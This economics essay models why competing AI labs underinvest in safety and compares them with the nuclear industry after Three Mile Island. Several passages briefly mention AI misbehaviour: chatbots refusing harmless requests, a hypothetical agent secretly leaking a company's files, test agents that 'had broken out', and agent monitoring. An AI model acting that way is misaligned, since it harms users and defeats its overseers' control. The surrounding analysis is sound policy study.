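Labs can duplicate work even when they publish. If two of them run the same experiment in the same month, neither learns much from the other's result. The running model leaves this out, since it counts a share β of every rival's research as new. Suppose instead that a lab has already found half of what each rival discovers, and can use half of the rest. The effective spillover rate is then ¼ instead of ½. With four fully liable labs, the gap shrinks from 2.5 to 1.75, but only because there is less to gain from sharing. The labs spend $170 billion more in total to reach the same 0.16% risk.

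Some repetition is useful, because a second team may discover that the first was wrong. More labs may also try more approaches. If each of four labs pursues a different method with an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%, compared with 30% if all four choose the same method. This gain depends on the number of approaches, which needn't match the number of labs. One large lab could fund four teams to try different methods, and four labs that hire from the same small group of researchers might all choose the same one.

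The benefit of variety also depends on the spillover. If labs keep their methods completely secret, a lab whose method fails can't learn from a rival whose method works, so each of the four has only a 30% chance of having a working method. If a successful method spreads to all of them, each has a 76% chance. Using secrecy to prevent free-riding would therefore remove the main safety benefit of having several labs.

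Varian's analysis includes a related advantage of larger groups. When everyone benefits from everyone's effort and some people can do the work more cheaply than others, a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do it very cheaply. Suppose that β = 1 and that each fully liable lab's price for a unit of research is equally likely to be anything from $20 billion to $60 billion. The cheapest lab then does all the research. Its price averages $40 billion when there is one lab, $28 billion when there are four and about $24 billion when there are ten. Each lab's chance of causing a catastrophe falls accordingly, from 0.04% to 0.028% and 0.024%.

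Varian's analysis can stop there because everyone in the model maintains the same system. Each AI lab runs its own system, so total risk still rises as labs are added, to about 0.11% with four labs and 0.24% with ten. Variety slows the increase but does not reverse it; without variety, the figures would be 0.16% and 0.40%.

Adding labs also raises the chance that at least one wrongly judges a system safe. Trout describes the unilateralist's curse, in which well-meaning groups each decide separately whether something is safe, and the most mistaken of them acts. If each lab has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its method controls a dangerous system, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 19% with four labs and 40% with ten. Labs that share their evidence can correct each other's errors, but if they all adopt the same popular method, a hidden flaw in it will affect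 them all.

### Fixed costs spread over smaller sales

Suppose a design change costs $100 million however many people use the product, and saves $1 in expected damages per user. A company with 200 million users would make the change. If four companies serve 50 million users each, none of them would, although together they would save $200 million.

*Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) analysed this effect in a market where companies first invest in safety and then decide how much to sell. As long as the products remain equally similar to each other, adding companies always lowers the safety effort of each. If the products are poor substitutes, a company invests mainly to lower its own costs, including the damages it expects to pay, and it invests too little. If they are close substitutes, it also invests to take sales from rivals, and it may invest too much.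 The more companies there are, the less similar the products need to be for overinvestment to occur. Entry can therefore reduce each company's safety effort but leave it above the social optimum, because the optimum also falls.

The fixed-cost effect is more relevant for catastrophic risks, where extra safety attracts few customers, and it does not depend on each lab having less at stake. Suppose four fully liable labs split the business of a single lab. Each does a quarter as much, so it starts with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 20%. Each still stops its safety research when that chance falls to 0.04%, as the single lab did. Total risk is then 0.16%, four times what it was with one lab, even though the industry is the same size.

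This is a market failure only if the labs can learn from each other. If they can't, each finding protects only a quarter of the industry, which makes it worth less to society as well as to the lab, so 0.16% is the best total risk the four can achieve. If findings can spread, with β = ½, the best total risk falls to 0.064%, but the labs stay at 0.16% because none of them counts the benefit to the others.

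Fixed costs can also break the rule that free-riding leaves risk unchanged. So far labs could cut their research a little at a time. Suppose instead that two fully liable labs can each buy either a $240 billion programme that yields 6 units of knowledge or nothing. If they keep their research secret, both buy it, and total risk is 0.10%. If β is 0.75 and one lab has bought the programme, the other gets 4.5 units for free, which lowers its chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.22%. Buying the programme too would save it only $222 billion, less than the programme costs, so it doesn't. Total risk is then 0.27%, higher than with no spillover. The world still comes out ahead in money, because it saves $240 billion on research and its expected loss rises by $173 billion. This seems most likely to happen with the exploratory research described earlier, which has large upfront costs.

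Evidence from other industries is thin. Trout cites a 1986 study by Farber and Martin, which found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, and later work that contradicts it. Ceccagnoli used a 1994 survey of industrial research in the United States and found that companies' research spending was proportional to their size. If safety research followed the same pattern, four equal labs would together do as much as one lab with all their business, and each would do a quarter of it. A fully liable single lab does 6.2 units of research, which lowers its risk to 0.04%, so each of the four would do about 1.55 units. If all four started at 20%, each lab's risk would fall to 4.2% if they kept their research secret and to 0.04% if they shared all of it.

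Ceccagnoli also found that a company invests more in cutting its costs when more of its rivals do no research, and that imitation discourages this investment less when there are more such rivals. Whether new labs do their own research may therefore matter as well as how many enter, at least for safety work that also lowers costs.

### Public goods and labs of different sizes

The standard economic theory of voluntarily funded public goods assumes that everyone can use everything the others contribute, which corresponds to β = 1. Its best-known result is that moving money from one contributor to another doesn't change the total unless the transfer is large enough to change who contributes. Each contributor cares about the total and not about who paid, so the one who loses $1 billion gives $1 billion less and the one who receives it gives $1 billion more. Labs in the running model likewise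 cut their research when rivals do more, because each wants a certain amount of usable knowledge and doesn't mind where it comes from.

Which labs contribute depends heavily on their size. Varian showed that with full sharing, the participant with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the work and everyone else free-rides, even when another participant could do the work more cheaply. Suppose a unit of research would cost $40 billion for a lab with a $3 trillion stake and $20 billion for a lab with a $1 trillion stake. The larger lab has more to gain per dollar, so it does the research, although the smaller lab could have done it for half the price.

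With partial sharing, the smaller lab may still do some research. Suppose two labs, worth $3 trillion and $1 trillion, each pay $40 billion per unit of research and lose their stakes only in their own accidents. With β = ½, the larger lab spends $102 billion and the smaller one spends $14 billion, which is 12% of the total even though it has a quarter of the market.

| Spillover rate β | Total risk, two labs worth $2 trillion each | Total risk, labs worth $3 trillion and $1 trillion |
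|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.75 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.7% |

Unequal labs are more dangerous than equal ones at low spillover rates, because the smaller lab has little to lose. Once β passes about 0.6, the smaller lab gets all the knowledge it wants from the spillover and stops its own research. It then has no research left to cut, so any further increase in the spillover makes it safer. With full sharing, it is as safe as the larger lab. The start-up described earlier is too small to fund any safety research, so more spillover makes it safer at any β.

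The order in which labs decide can undo this. If the larger lab could commit first to doing no research, the smaller one would have to pay for its own, and would stop once its chance of causing a catastrophe fell to 4%. With full sharing, the larger lab's chance would also be 4%. Its expected loss would be $120 billion, compared with $148 billion in research costs and expected losses if it did the research itself, so it would rather leave the research to the smaller lab. Total risk would be 8%, higher than the 5.3% under complete secrecy. Varian likewise found that reliability is never higher, and may be lower, when participants decide in turn than when they decide at the same time.

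The larger lab would need some way to commit to its refusal. Once the smaller lab had finished, another unit of research would save the larger lab $120 billion and cost it $40 billion, so if it still had a safety team, it would do that research after all.

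## How the two failures combine

Real labs face both failures at once. The combined gap is the product of the two separate gaps if a lab loses its stake only when its own systems fail, but not if one lab's disaster ruins all of them.

### Own-accident harm: the failures multiply

Suppose each lab loses its stake L only in an accident of its own. If h is a lab's remaining chance of causing a catastrophe, one more unit of research is worth L·h to the lab that buys it. The same unit prevents D·h of expected losses from that lab's systems, and another β·D·h from the systems of each of its n − 1 rivals. The gap is therefore

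gap = [D·h + (n − 1)·β·D·h] / (L·h) = (D/L) × (1 + β(n − 1))

With four labs and β = ½, the gap is 100 × 2.5 = 250, as in the opening example. The lab counts a hundredth of the damage its own systems might do and none of the damage its findings might prevent at other labs.

New entrants increase both factors, so going from four labs to eight raises the gap from 250 to 900.

### Shared catastrophe: the failures merge

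Now suppose a catastrophe costs every lab its stake, whichever lab caused it. When rivals use a lab's findings, they now protect that lab as well as themselves. One more unit of research is worth L·h to the lab through its own systems, and another β·L·h through the systems of each rival. The benefit to the world is the same as before, so

gap = [D·h × (1 + β(n − 1))] / [L·h × (1 + β(n − 1))] = D/L

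The spillover factor cancels out, so with four labs the gap is 100 at any spillover rate. In the opening example, the project would be worth $500 million to the lab instead of $200 million, and the gap would be $50 billion divided by $500 million, or 100.

The lab still receives no payment from its rivals. But it bears one hundredth of the damage from any catastrophe, so it now undervalues the safety of their systems and its own by the same factor. The knowledge spillover therefore no longer adds to the gap.

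If each lab is harmed only by its own accidents, it stops buying research when L·h = c, as before. If an accident at any lab harms them all, each lab stops when L·h × (1 + β(n − 1)) = c. The table shows the total risk for four labs.

| Spillover rate β | Own-accident harm | Shared catastrophe | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 6.4% | 0.064% |
| 1 | 16% | 4% | 0.04% |

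With own-accident harm, a lab wants only its own systems to be safe, so free-riding again leaves the risk unchanged.

When the catastrophe is shared, the lab also wants its rivals' systems to be safe, and research that spreads makes them safer. At β = 1, one finding protects the lab's $1 trillion stake against accidents at all four labs, so it is worth as much to the lab as it would be to a single lab with a $4 trillion stake. Each lab therefore reduces its own risk to 1%, as the single lab did, and the four labs' risks total 4%.

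Labs still spend less when they can learn from each other. Total spending falls from $258 billion at β = 0 to $162 billion at β = ½ and $120 billion at β = 1. But they cut spending by less than they could while keeping risk constant, so risk falls too.

Spillovers can also prevent the collapse described earlier. Seven labs facing a shared catastrophe bought no research because a unit of research cost $40 billion and was worth only $30 billion to each lab. If half of each finding reaches the other six labs, the same unit is worth $120 billion to the lab that buys it, because it also reduces the danger from the other labs. All seven then buy research until each has about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, which lowers the overall chance from 79% to 13%.

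None of this helps with care, which protects only the lab that pays for it. A lab might have to choose between a precaution and a piece of research that would make its own systems equally safe. In a shared catastrophe with β = ½, it should value the research 2.5 times as highly as the precaution. If each lab were harmed only by its own accidents, it would value the two equally.

### Where real catastrophes lie

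Most disasters would fall between these two cases. Let s be the share of its stake that a lab loses when a rival causes the catastrophe. The gap is then

gap = (D/L) × (1 + β(n − 1)) / (1 + sβ(n − 1))

If a lab loses half its stake when a rival has a catastrophe, the gap for four labs at β = ½ is 143, and total risk is about 9%.

Human extinction is the clearest example of s = 1. A disaster that led governments to ban the technology, as Bova and colleagues suggested might happen, would come close. Smaller incidents are closer to own-accident harm. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, California sued OpenAI rather than the whole industry. So the two failures probably merge for the worst catastrophes and come closer to multiplying for lesser ones.

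The share s can even be negative, because a lab may gain from a rival's ruin. Suppose one of the four labs has an accident and the other three split its $1 trillion of business equally. Each survivor gains $333 billion. In the opening example, making the three rivals safer would then cost the lab $100 million in expected gains, leaving the project worth only $100 million to it. The gap would be 500. In the running model, total risk at β = ½ would be 32%, twice what it is under secrecy, because each lab would hold back research that might save its competitors. (These risks are too large to add up reliably. The exact figure is 28%.)

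A lab whose safety findings would help its rivals would rather keep them secret, but a lab that would suffer from a rival's accident has reason to give its safety research away.

### Do customers switch labs or give up on AI?

There is a commercial argument that s is positive for safety failures, even those far smaller than a catastrophe. If one lab's model can't do a company's accounts, a rival lab can easily show that its own can, and the company switches. But suppose an AI agent secretly passes the company's files to one of the company's competitors. Such failures are rare, so a rival lab would struggle to prove that its own agent would never do the same, and the company may stop using AI agents altogether. The company can also recover from a badly done task by trying another model, but it can't recover from a catastrophe that way.

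If this argument is right, we would expect labs to share safety research but guard capabilities research. We would also expect them to spend too little on safety, because most of the benefit of a trusted industry goes to their rivals. The shared costs of a catastrophe weaken the incentive to spend on safety in the same way, but on a larger scale.

One objection is that much safety work improves the product in ways customers can see. For example, chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, and anyone can compare two chatbots by asking both the same question. A lab that trains its model to refuse only dangerous requests will win customers, so it has a reason to keep the method to itself. This objection was probably stronger when preventing unwanted refusals was a larger share of the labs' safety work. It hardly applies to research on whether a model is secretly pursuing goals of its own.

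The argument also depends on customers being unable to tell which lab is safer. Better independent testing would help careful labs win business. It might also give them a reason to stop sharing safety findings, since those findings would become a competitive advantage.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

Accidents at nuclear power plants show that one company's failure can badly damage other companies in its industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, which became less profitable and expanded more slowly. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout recounts that Three Mile Island convinced American plant owners that they were "hostages of each other" and would have to police one another.

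Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research, collects the best methods and sends each operator a report card. They also set up an insurer, owned by the companies it insures, that accepts only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set its prices. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once forced out two senior executives of a plant owner by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers this unusually effective self-regulation and partly credits the government, which could revoke licences or impose stricter rules.

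The owners behaved much as one would expect in the shared-catastrophe case. They had good reason to share what they knew about safety, but a careless operator could still save money while putting everyone's reputation at risk. Sharing the best methods did not ensure that each plant would use them, so the industry also needed inspections.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide information from the public. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, evidence of failings at both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

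AI labs may find it harder to cooperate in this way because they compete directly. Most American electricity companies at the time had regional monopolies, so a plant owner could share a safety method without risking the loss of customers to the company it had helped. Trout sees a possible beginning in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but thinks it has a very long way to go.

It is also unclear how bad an AI accident would have to be to hurt every lab. The Hugging Face break-in was evidently not bad enough, since investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion four months later. The plant owners organised only after an accident showed them what they could lose.

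### When a safety warning helps a rival

Some safety findings also reveal what a system can do. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model had found serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to it and began helping others fix the flaws. By announcing the model, Anthropic warned people about a danger but also let competitors know that it had built a model capable of finding such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

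In Ding's model, a lab that finds proof of a dangerous capability can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets outsiders protect themselves. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that sees the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. This hurts an advanced lab more, because it has a larger lead to lose.

Ding illustrates this with invented numbers. Among labs that have found a danger, 70% are advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up if there is at least a 60% chance that the lab issuing the warning is advanced. If the rival never sped up in response, the two kinds of lab would be equally willing to warn, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs and the rival would gain by speeding up. But if the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced labs would stay silent that only 44% of warnings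 would come from them, and the rival would not gain by speeding up.

The rival settles on speeding up after 61% of warnings, and at that point exactly 60% of the warnings come from advanced labs. Advanced labs' findings matter most, but only 18% of the advanced labs that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28% of other labs that do.

A shared accident risk gives labs a reason to warn despite the competition. Ding proves that voluntary warnings make an accident less likely overall if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. A lab would not take on the burden of warning, or provoke its rival, unless the warning did more good than harm. But with Ding's numbers, only about 4% of labs that found a danger would publish it for this reason alone.

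Extra rewards for warning, such as subsidies or good publicity, lead labs to issue more warnings but can make the world less safe. If the reward is large enough, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the added danger outweighs the benefit of the precautions. A confidential channel works better in Ding's example, even though it reaches fewer of the people who could take precautions. When labs can choose between a confidential report and a public warning, 31% of advanced labs that find a danger disclose it in one of these two ways, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings.

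These results depend on the rival having a chance of catching up. If the leader were too far ahead, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead. Ding does not claim to know whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but the programme had already existed for two months.

A lab risks tipping off rivals mainly when it publishes test results from its newest models. It can try a new method for detecting deception on an old model and publish the method without telling rivals much about its next release. We should therefore expect labs to share their methods more openly than their results.

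### How each failure would affect a lab's behaviour

The two failures should affect labs' behavior differently. If every lab had to pay in full for the damage its own systems caused, only the knowledge spillover would remain. In the opening example, the lab's method would save its three rivals $10 billion each, or $30 billion in total, so the lab would have good reason to keep it secret while it looked for a way to charge them. If it saw no way to charge, it might skip the research and wait for someone else to do it. But it would still take every precaution worth its cost, and its chance of causing a catastrophe would fall to 0.04%.

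If labs instead bear only their own stakes, the same method saves each rival $100 million, or $300 million in total. Keeping it secret is worth a hundredth as much as before. Modest benefits from publishing, such as a good reputation and more job applications from scientists, could easily outweigh that. If the labs also fear a shared catastrophe, they gain directly from giving the method away. But a lab would take far too few precautions with its own models, and would stop adding them once the chance of catastrophe fell to 4%.

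If the knowledge spillover is the larger problem, we would expect labs to keep their general safety research secret or not do it, but to take full precautions. If the catastrophe externality is larger, we would expect them to publish that research freely but take too few precautions.

### What labs publish

*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has the best count of the safety research that labs publish. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute extended a list begun by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, which covers technical research that might help prevent extreme harm from AI and leaves out work on hallucinations.

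| Lab | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 |
| OpenAI | 28 |
| Meta | 9 |
| Alibaba | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 |

The three leading labs do not appear to be withholding their general research. Across all the companies, the number of papers rose from 22 in 2023 to 40 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, with another 24 in the first five months of 2026. OpenAI told the institute that it had also started a blog for safety research in progress and that it gives away its tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning.

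The papers also seem influential. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety and reliability papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had far more citations than those from leading universities. It also mentions a suggestion that Google DeepMind might be publishing less research in general for competitive reasons. The company's safety papers fell from 13 in 2023 to 11 and then 9, but it had already published 7 by the end of May 2026.

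Some labs also pay for research they can't expect to keep to themselves. OpenAI promised $7.5 million to an independent alignment fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Google DeepMind has a fund that gives outside researchers $5–15 million a year. Anthropic pays and supervises outside researchers for four months at a time. These are small sums for such large companies, so they are better evidence of the labs' willingness to share research than of their willingness to spend on it.

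Labs are less open about their own products. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before, and rarely reported how their most advanced models scored on tests of responsible behaviour. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body if a model proved too dangerous to release. If Ding's argument is right, we would expect labs to be open about methods but reticent about particular models, as they are here, although a lab might also stay quiet to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits.

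The labs without any papers on the list may be free-riding on the others. But if the knowledge spillover were their only problem, they would carefully apply the others' findings. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing overall grades for safety, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A lab with no safety team can make little use of published research. Small stakes may be part of the explanation. Investors valued Mistral at roughly $14 billion in September 2025, far below the $200 billion at which a lab in the running model starts to buy safety research.

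A lab can contribute without publishing papers. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral release models that outsiders can download and study, and DeepSeek has also released copies saved partway through training.

### What labs spend and apply

Spending is harder to observe. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure probably understates the company's effort because it leaves out work that improves safety and capabilities together, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model does.

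Nobody knows what share of its resources Anthropic should devote to safety, so the 6% figure alone doesn't show that it spends too little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its measurements to change if labs coordinated on slowing down. If the safety share is one of the measurements that would change, competition is affecting how Anthropic divides its resources.

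There is more evidence on precautions, and some of it suggests that labs take fewer than they know how to take or have promised. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier AI in 2025. When the Future of Life Institute asked in 2026 how far companies had implemented their plans, Google DeepMind said fully, Anthropic and Meta said mostly, and OpenAI said its work was still in progress. The institute had already found a gap between promises and practice in its previous index, as Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

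Labs have also weakened some of their safety promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development whenever its safety measures could not keep up with its models. By 2026 it promised to delay only while it believed it had a significant lead. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind first said it would pause in certain circumstances, then said it might, and then removed the commitment.

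This looks like too little care, but it could have causes other than the catastrophe externality. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what several developers do, and that taking strong precautions could be counterproductive unless others did too. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, airlines have a similar reason not to screen luggage alone. A lab might also abandon a pledge because it feared losing the race. Either reason could lead a lab to publish its safety research while delaying its products less than it should.

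Even when a lab has clearly published a method and not used it, it may have an innocent reason. OpenAI published a study in which it trained one of its freely downloadable models to be as dangerous as possible, to see how much harm someone else could do with it. It did not run this test on GPT-5.5, and told the institute that a different test was more suitable because outsiders could use GPT-5.5 only through OpenAI's own service and could not retrain it freely.

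Some precautions are extensive. IT之家 reported that Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. An outsider can't judge whether reviewing 50 is enough without knowing what the other flagged conversations contained. OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents, yet it learned from Hugging Face that other agents, which it was testing, had broken out.

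The index's grades are also a weak measure of care because a lab that takes a precaution and tells nobody may get the same grade as one that does nothing. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that reviewers relied largely on public information and that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey.

The behaviour of the three leading labs fits the catastrophe externality better than the knowledge spillover, since they publish a good deal of general safety research and there are signs that they take too few precautions. But this doesn't show that spillovers are harmless. Published papers are themselves spillovers, and counting them leaves out projects that labs turned down because rivals would have received much of the benefit, such as the method in the opening example.

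Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. Records of rejected safety projects, and the reasons for rejecting them, would show whether labs were leaving research to their rivals. Ding suggests requiring labs to give their test results confidentially to an oversight body, which could compare them with the warnings labs choose to publish. If the same body recorded which precautions followed each result, it could also see whether labs were acting on what they knew.

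## When safety knowledge is spent on faster development

A lab that finds a way to make its systems safer can keep the lower risk, or it can build more powerful systems that would have been too dangerous before. The running model has so far excluded the second option.

Economists call this response risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell applied the idea to AI in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024).

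### A lab with no rivals

In Trammell's model, a single lab decides how many steps of capability, C, to build. Safety knowledge, S, makes each step less dangerous. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

P = exp(−C/S)

so doubling S lets the lab build twice as much at the same risk. (While the risk is small, one unit of knowledge in the running model multiplies S by about 2.7.) If there is no catastrophe, the lab ends up with C + k, where k is what it has if it builds nothing. If there is one, it ends up with nothing. It therefore tries to make P × (C + k) as large as possible.

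A small extra step raises C + k by a proportion 1/(C + k) for each unit built, and lowers P by a proportion 1/S. The lab stops when the two are equal, which gives

C = S − k

If S is less than k, it builds nothing. Otherwise its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises if k is positive.

Suppose the lab is worth $4 trillion now and each step adds $1 trillion, so k = 4. The table shows what the lab does when there is no limit to what it can usefully build, and when steps beyond the twelfth add no value.

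| Safety knowledge S | Steps built, no limit | Chance of catastrophe | Steps built, limit of 12 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 4 | 39% | 4 | 39% |
| 16 | 12 | 53% | 12 | 53% |
| 32 | 28 | 58% | 12 | 31% |
| 120 | 116 | 62% | 12 | 10% |

The percentages come from a formula chosen for convenience and are not estimates. Without a limit, the lab more than cancels out each improvement in safety, because it has something to lose and at first holds back to protect it. If k were zero, the lab would cancel out each improvement exactly, and the chance of catastrophe would always be 63%. If k were negative, meaning that the people in charge thought life without AI was worse than the catastrophe, the lab would cancel out only part of each improvement.

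The limit changes the result because a lab that already builds everything worth building can't respond to better safety by building more. Trammell compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was safe enough to be common, further improvements made each flight safer, since pilots had little to gain from recklessness.

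One reader of Trammell's post objected that AI labs show little of the restraint the model requires. If they are already going about as fast as they can, safety work makes them safer without speeding them up. Trammell agreed that safety concerns were not holding labs back much in 2024, but expected this to change if systems became far more valuable and far more dangerous.

### When responding to safety makes the world worse off

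Risk compensation isn't necessarily bad. People who drive faster because their brakes are better may reasonably prefer to save time. Risk compensation becomes a problem when someone else bears the risk.

Suppose the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion and each step of capability is worth $5 trillion to the world, including the lab's $1 trillion. When S rises from 4 to 8, the lab builds four steps. Its expected value rises from $4 trillion to $4.9 trillion, but the world's drops from $100 trillion to $73 trillion.

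A lab that counted everyone's gains and losses would behave as if k were 20, because the world has $100 trillion to lose and gains $5 trillion a step. It would still build nothing at S = 8. At S = 40 it would build 20 steps and accept a 39% chance of catastrophe, but the world's expected value would be $121 trillion. (Anyone who finds that gamble appalling values the loss at more than $100 trillion, and a lab that shared this view would build less.)

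This does not depend on the formula. A lab with better safety knowledge can always keep its plans unchanged and face a lower risk. If it counts the whole loss from a catastrophe and still chooses to build more, the world must gain more from the extra capability than it loses from the extra danger. So without the catastrophe externality, better safety knowledge might still raise the risk, but a single well-informed lab's response to it could not leave the world worse off on average.

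The qualifier "well-informed" matters because labs and their critics may disagree mainly about how dangerous advanced AI is, rather than about what they want. Another reader suspected this, since many people in both groups believe that safe, advanced AI would bring enormous benefits. Trammell accepted that differences in belief might be the larger cause, but thought that preferences differ too, because someone who cares mostly about the next few decades has more reason to hurry than someone who cares about the distant future.

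If the $4 trillion lab believes it has twice as much safety knowledge as it really has, it still responds to more safety knowledge by building more. When its real safety knowledge (S) rises from 4 to 8, it builds 12 steps instead of four, and the true chance of catastrophe rises from 63% to 78%. The same mistake can lead even a lab that counts the whole loss to take on more risk. At S = 10 that lab would build nothing, but at S = 20 it would build 20 steps, believing the chance of catastrophe to be 39% when it was really 63%. The world's expected value would fall to $74 trillion. Making labs pay for all the harm they cause would therefore not protect the world from an overconfident lab.

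### Rivals that are holding back

Competition makes safety improvements even less reassuring. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. It finds that when the rivals are holding back from the most dangerous versions, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those versions safer.

In the model, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity.

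In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from their parameters, if the two states settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
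| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful one | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can | 17% |
| 5% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can | 5% |

Safety research that lowers the risk of a single deployment from 22% to 16% therefore makes the race about four times as dangerous. Even if research cuts that risk to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the race is slightly more dangerous than when both sides were too frightened to deploy their best weapons.

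Greater enmity makes this reversal less likely. States that are desperate to win already deploy their most powerful versions, so safer technology reduces the danger without making them much less restrained.

Stafford and colleagues distinguish risk compensation, which is taking more risk because an action has become less likely to do harm, from moral hazard, which is taking more risk because the harm falls on someone else. A lab that ignores outside losses is subject to both. But their result also holds when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it. Each side may still take risks because it fears losing, and both can end up worse off than if they had agreed to be careful. So if labs are racing, even one that bears all the harm from its own accidents may respond badly to better safety knowledge.

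A similar reversal can occur between commercial firms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each keep developing a technology until they stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from further development, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival also stops.

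Suppose each step raises a firm's profits by 5%, no matter how far its rival has got, and the risk of disaster from taking a step starts at zero and grows by one percentage point with every step. If the firms can see each other's decisions, they stop after five steps, when the risk of another step equals the 5% gain in profit. By then the total chance of disaster is about 12%. If a safety finding halves the risk at every point, they stop after ten steps and the total chance is 22%.

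Safety research can also encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, described earlier, firms did better by racing than by keeping pace with safety research unless racing carried a disaster risk of about 10% a year. That example assumes safety research advances at half the speed of an all-out race. If it advanced at three quarters of that speed, firms keeping pace could develop faster and would give up less profit by not racing, so a risk of 5% a year would be enough to make pacing the better choice. They show more generally that faster safety progress favours pacing.

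Firms that keep pace with safety research use every safety advance to develop faster, but they take no extra risk by doing so. A finding that only makes it less deadly to run ahead of safety research leads firms to take more risk, because it makes racing more attractive.

### Rivals that are already racing

Gan's three labs start in an all-out race, putting half of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. In one experiment, Gan made safety research more productive at all three labs.

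| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if labs don't speed up | Capability research after labs adjust | Chance of catastrophe after labs adjust | Share of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

More productive safety research removes much of the danger early, so delaying another month reduces it by less. Labs therefore have less reason to wait. In the last row, they cannot speed up any further because they already use all their computing power for capability research, apart from the 5% for safety.

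The labs also sped up when Gan made safety research a quarter less productive. A month's delay then reduced the risk too little to be worth the wait, and the chance of catastrophe rose to 89%. Applying the same speed rule to all three labs didn't eliminate risk compensation either. When safety research became 1.25 times as productive, the best rule let them put 0.22% of their computing power into capability research instead of 0.06%, though risk still fell from 5.8% to 4.9%.

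In another experiment, Gan required every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs also sped up by putting all of their remaining computing power into capability research, leaving none for customers. Interpolating between Gan's other results suggests that the chance would have fallen to about 46% if they had not sped up. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it was 4.1%.

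These figures probably overstate how readily labs would speed up. A real lab would lose revenue if it took computing power away from serving customers, but the labs in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the race.

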